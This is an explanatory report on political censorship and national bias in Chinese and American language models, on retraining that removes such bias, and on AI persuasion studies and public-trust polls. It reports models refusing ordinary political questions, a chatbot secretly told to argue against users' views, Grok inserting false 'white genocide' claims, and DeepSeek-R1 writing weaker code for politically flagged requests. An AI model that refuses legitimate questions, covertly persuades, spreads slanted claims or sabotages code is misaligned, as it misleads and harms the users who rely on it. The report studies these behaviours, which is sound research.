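In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that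 DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such narratives as American ones. That ratio fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but in English it was about two.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with more questions than it had used for DeepSeek, so the two models' scores are not comparable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and less than that in Spanish and Arabic. The scores in languages other than Chinese are the relevant ones for most importing states.

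CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and it looked only for Chinese narratives, so its results can't show whether American models repeat their own government's talking points. But academic researchers have also found large differences between models on Chinese politics.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely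 wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu think government censorship is an important cause, though they can't prove it. Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests weaker technology doesn't fully explain the gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one in the study released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

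Those rules give companies a strong reason to be cautious. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, explains that a company must submit 2,000 test questions before it can offer a model to the Chinese public. The model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90 percent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions, but companies probably write those questions themselves.

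CEIAS tested whether such rules also affect answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 (kept to the country in question) to 3 (almost entirely Chinese official rhetoric).

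About a third of Kimi K2.5's answers on sensitive topics turned to Chinese Communist Party messaging, as did about a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer soon moved on to the party's leadership. The topic triggered such messaging whether or not the country was friendly to China. On the ten worst topics, the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. Answers about culture, geography and most economic subjects were normal unless the question was about Taiwan.

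The experiment had no American models for comparison, and CEIAS asked each question only once per language. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions, so a ministry that runs the models itself could get different answers.

### Do models favour their makers' countries?

The audits above mostly look for censorship. Other researchers have tried to measure political values more broadly, including those of Western models.

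In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable it was. They did this because models often answer inconsistently when asked directly for their opinions. Western models described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Models prompted in Chinese described critics of China relatively unfavourably.

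Buyl and colleagues make no claim about which models are neutral. They also found that American models differ markedly on progressive values, so the "American values" being exported could be quite different depending on which company sells the model. They tested the models in late 2024, and all of them are now old.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of development at which national bias appears. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer as they want. This second stage is called post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their post-trained versions:

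1. They wrote scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries.
2. They asked which country had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably. They kept only the scenarios in which the two answers usually agreed.
3. They swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results, because models often favour whichever option comes first.
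4. They expressed each model's preference in log-odds. Zero is neutral, and a score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of a country.

Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, which is close to neutral. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models became less favourable to China after post-training, while three of the four Chinese models, all except 01.AI's Yi, became more favourable.

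However, Qwen was the only one of the seven that ended up clearly pro-China. If post-training moved models in random directions, at least six of the seven would still move toward their makers' countries, or at least six away from them, about one time in eight. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study is decent evidence that companies can introduce a national bias after the main training, but weak evidence that they usually do.

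*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found no such home bias. It gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. It varied the nationalities of the user and of the person or group that would lose power, then counted refusals. Both countries' models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The maker's country had no detectable effect on the direction of this bias.

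The two results are compatible, because refusing a request is different from judging a military dispute. The national differences in PowerBench were also small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between targets on the American side and targets on the Chinese side. This evidence gives a Brazilian company that uses a Chinese model to negotiate with an American supplier little reason to expect the model to favor China.

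Models from the same country can also differ widely. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and found only 13 clear refusals, although DeepSeek's R1 showed strong censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests based on harmless claims and with requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the requests based on harmless claims and 18 percent of those based on critical ones, but the rate fell by less than 10 points for ten of the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

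The effect of language is less settled. CAISI and CEIAS found more party messaging in Chinese. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi did worse in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. An importing state that wants to know how a model behaves in Swahili or Portuguese has to test it in that language.

American models can also spread false stories about an importing country's politics. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost at once because the claims were so out of place.

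### What retraining removes

If national bias mostly comes from post-training, a buyer with the weights should be able to remove it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews two ways of doing this with DeepSeek-R1. Some groups trained the model further on factual answers to questions it had refused, while others found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both methods reduced political refusals and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

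Refusals are easier to detect than slanted answers, though. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by a Swedish defence agency, tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and others that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of what the report calls information guidance, which includes leaving out criticism and promoting official views.

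One of the companies, Abeja in Japan, built a model on Qwen 2.5 with Japanese government support. Its answers about Xinjiang briefly listed allegations of human rights abuses and added Beijing's denials. One answer included a statement that the model was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. When Colville and colleagues asked about the disputed Senkaku Islands, the answer acknowledged that Japan held them. When they added the islands' Chinese name to the question, the answer described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times.

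NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek V3. Its answers to some sensitive questions reflected the underlying model when people wrote in Chinese or made typing errors. Colville and colleagues usually asked each question only three times, so their examples show that bias can survive adaptation but not how often it does. They also found that local developers in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote a narrower definition of rights. Retraining a model may therefore replace one government's restrictions with the buyer's own.

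In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported a more encouraging result. It trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both models with 152 pairs of prompts, each pair containing one prompt about China and one about something similar elsewhere. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they had existed.

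But CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* explains that the new model started from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, rather than a Chinese one, and kept GPT-OSS's behaviour on political questions. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and designed the training around financial reasoning. The result is reassuring for a company that wants to copy DeepSeek's skills into an American model, but it doesn't show what happens when Singapore or Uganda builds directly on Qwen.

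A buyer may also get different answers from the same model depending on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models. The answers from a version on Amazon's cloud did not. However, *R1dacted* found censorship in R1 even when it ran locally, so hosting a model outside China doesn't reliably remove censorship.

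Bias can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. When the request included politically sensitive details, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, severe flaws became up to 50 percent more likely. An audit with only political questions would miss this.

### Whether a biased model changes minds

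A biased answer changes opinion only if someone asks the question and believes the answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether both happen in ordinary use. They built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They gave the voters four weeks to get used to the service, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

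One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them about universal basic income.

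Velez and colleagues measured opinion with three questions. The covert argument moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On the question of whether people would support a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The confidence interval for the covert effect on this question ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero.

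The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. For people who did get the message, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument, and the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

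The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to influence users would probably lose customers, at least where they had alternatives. Users in Belarus, for example, have fewer options.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI persuades people once they engage in an argument. British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in agreement, compared with a chat about something non-political.

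| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

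The two studies are consistent on how persuasive an open argument is, and they conflict only if one assumes that such arguments are common. On Velez and colleagues' platform, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years. Most people outside East Asia probably ask about Taiwan even less often.

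#### Why neither study tests a foreign supplier

Velez and colleagues studied Americans discussing an American policy on an American service. DeepSeek supplied one of the models, but the researchers wrote the instructions, and the subject had nothing to do with China's interests. Hackenburg and colleagues came a little closer to testing imported influence, since their British participants talked to American models. But those models argued for positions on British policy that the debaters had chosen, and there was no British-made model for comparison. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites similar experiments in which AI persuaded voters in Canada and Poland, which both import AI, but those experiments also measured deliberate persuasion.

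The claim about exporting values concerns a slower effect. A direct test would give people in one country a Chinese, an American or a local model at random, with no special instructions, and compare their views of China and the United States months later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each. Researchers could use fewer if they adjusted for participants' initial opinions.

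A government could also go further than these experiments did, by having a company train a model specifically to persuade or by keeping up a campaign for years. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Some users also ask political questions all the time. A foreign ministry that uses Kimi to summarise other countries' positions on sanctions is much more exposed to the bias CEIAS found than a family that uses it to plan holidays.

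### What people in importing states want

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these medians across the countries:

| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
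| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely around these medians. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics did not. More adults trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7 percent of Japanese adults trusted it. Younger people were often more favourable to China. In Spain, 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted it on AI, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

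These answers seem to reflect general feelings about a country as much as views about AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from wanting to buy its companies' products. The EU was the most trusted, although it builds few of the models people use.

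A June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, by the London consultancy Public First, asked more directly about models. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, though the measurements of leading models don't support this. People trusted models from their own country most. Japanese models came next, just ahead of American ones, and Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters of people said it was important to keep their data in their own country.

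European surveys show a similar wish for independence. Euronews' *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (2026) reported the results of a Eurobarometer survey on 24 June. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026), published on 30 October, found that 67 percent of people across the EU favoured European alternatives in areas such as AI and social media. Euronews published *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) on 2 December.

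These results can't show whether Europeans' trust in the United States on AI fell after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, because the surveys asked different questions. The Eurobarometer results came out while Fable 5 was still offline, but the interviews had probably taken place before the order. Many Europeans already distrusted the United States on AI when Pew surveyed them a year earlier. Repeating Pew's 2025 question in the same countries would give a better idea of whether trust has fallen, although the answers would also reflect everything else Washington had done in the meantime.

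People's answers to pollsters are also a poor guide to which models they use. Most respondents in the Public First poll who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In a survey of 292 European AI users in the first half of 2025, cited by Colville and colleagues, 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models. The respondents included developers and AI companies, who can run a model on their own machines and may care more about its price than about its answers on Taiwan.
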